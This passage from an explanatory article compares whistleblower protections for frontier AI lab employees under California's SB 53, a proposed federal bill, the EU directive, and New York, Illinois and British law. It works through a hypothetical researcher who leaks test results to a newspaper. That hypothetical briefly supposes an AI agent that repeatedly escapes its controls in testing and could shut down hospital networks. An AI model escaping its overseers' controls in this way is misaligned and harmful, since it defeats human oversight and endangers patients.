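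Sayidali and colleagues write that state laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, with New York as the exception. Illinois is now an exception too, because amendments to its Whistleblower Act that took effect in 2025 cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Once the RAISE Act or SB 315 is in force, breaching it would also be illegal conduct that employees could report under these general laws.

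A federal law could override some of these state laws. On 23 July 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national safety rules for the most advanced AI developers. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By the end of November, however, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only less stringent state laws, according to Lau and colleagues, who cited Politico. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

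The general whistleblower laws would probably survive either version because they regulate employment generally, not AI. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code is at greater risk because it applies only to frontier developers. A company could argue that the section is part of the state safety law Congress meant to replace, while an employee could reply that it governs employment contracts, not model development.

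Grassley's bill would protect reports about breaches of federal law but not state law, so it would not automatically cover an engineer who reported a breach of SB 53's safety rules. It would cover the engineer if Congress passed it and also adopted equivalent federal safety rules.

### The laws compared

The federal bill is not yet law. The entries for SB 53 describe section 1107.1 and leave out the general right of California employees to report illegal conduct.

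| Law | People covered | Subject matter | Permitted recipients | Effect on contracts | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with power to act | Bans terms that prevent a protected report | Lawsuit, early court order, legal fees; fines up to $10,000 |
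| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security failures, breaches of federal law, failures to respond to serious dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, managers | No waiver of rights; no compulsory arbitration | Labor Department, then federal court; reinstatement and double back pay |
| EU directive | Current and former workers, applicants, contractors and some others | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer and authorities; the public under conditions | No waiver; no liability for a disclosure needed to reveal a breach | National courts and penalties |
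| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | Breaches of law; dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | No express rule | Lawsuit; reinstatement, back pay and a penalty up to $10,000 |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees | Breaches of law; dangers to public health or safety | Managers and government bodies | Bans policies that prevent reports to the government | Lawsuit by the employee or the attorney general |

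### A former researcher goes to a newspaper

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco finds that her company's new AI agent repeatedly escapes its controls in tests and can shut down hospital computer networks. She reasonably believes it could kill more than 50 people in one attack. The company has published everything the law requires and followed its own framework, so it has broken no law. She leaves, and six months later gives the test results to a newspaper. Her confidentiality agreement still applies, and she signed a non-disparagement clause when she left.

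SB 53 would not protect her. The danger is serious enough to qualify, but a newspaper is not a permitted recipient, and she may no longer be a covered employee. The federal bill would cover her as a former employee, but it does not protect disclosures to the press either. New York's and Illinois's laws cover dangers that break no law, but they also limit who may receive a disclosure, and she worked in California.

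The EU directive could protect a disclosure to a newspaper, but she would need a connection to work in the EU and evidence of a breach. If the agent used a general-purpose model powerful enough to come under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, the developer would have to assess and reduce that risk. Launching the agent without doing so might be unlawful in Europe even though it was lawful in California. If the company had met those duties, she would have nothing to report under the directive.

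British law comes closest to protecting her, because it covers dangers to health or safety even when no law has been broken, and it can protect disclosures to the press. But she would need to have worked under British employment law and to meet its conditions for going public. The federal trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to newspapers, and *McLaren Macomb*, the labour board's decision on severance agreements, concerns the staff's own working conditions rather than a threat to hospitals.

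On these facts, none of the American laws in the table protects her. The company could sue her for breaking the confidentiality agreement, and she would have to persuade a court that enforcing it would violate public policy. If the company had released her from the non-disparagement clause, she could safely say she thought the agent was dangerous, but she could not safely publish the test results.

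She would do better to take the results to an official. If Grassley's bill had passed, it would protect her if she gave them to a member of Congress, provided she reasonably believed that the company had failed to respond properly to the danger. The member could then raise the matter in public. But she would not control whether or when that happened, and an official who did not understand or care about the results might do nothing.

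### How much the law should protect

Employers have good reasons to want limits on these laws. A researcher who disagrees with a launch may sincerely call it dangerous, and a broad statute would then make it risky to dismiss them, even for unrelated reasons. Leaked technical details can be dangerous, as Joshua Achiam argued in opposing the Right to Warn letter. Managers can also fairly expect to hear about a problem before outsiders do.

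Concerns like these can explain the narrower terms in SB 53. The late changes removed contractors, limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the law's safety rules from $10 million to $1 million.

Sayidali and colleagues answer that "substantial and specific danger" is a familiar standard. It has protected federal employees for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The requirement of reasonable belief also excludes people who merely dislike a decision. This is a good answer to the fear that any disagreement over a launch would become a protected report, although judges have little experience applying the standard to predictions about AI.

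A high threshold also excludes familiar dangers. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to the same article. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Concerns about a product's effects on children would rarely involve more than 50 serious injuries in one incident, so she could have had difficulty using section 1107.1 even if OpenAI had dismissed her for raising them.

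Whistleblower groups also want to protect outside evaluators. Under Grassley's bill, OpenAI would not count as the employer of a METR employee who tests its models, so it could cut off that person's access in response to a report. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone to whom a company gives access to a private AI system under a written agreement. Because giving evaluators access is mostly voluntary, a company might respond by letting fewer of them in. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring the largest developers to accept outside assessment.

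The hardest question is whether to protect disclosure to the public. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that American law has no precedent for letting employees disclose such risks directly to the public. They propose allowing it when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent, and they exclude classified information. A published secret can't be taken back, which is a strong objection to disclosing technical details but a much weaker one when a former employee only wants to say that a launch was reckless. Congress could void non-disparagement clauses for criticism about AI safety while leaving confidentiality duties in place.
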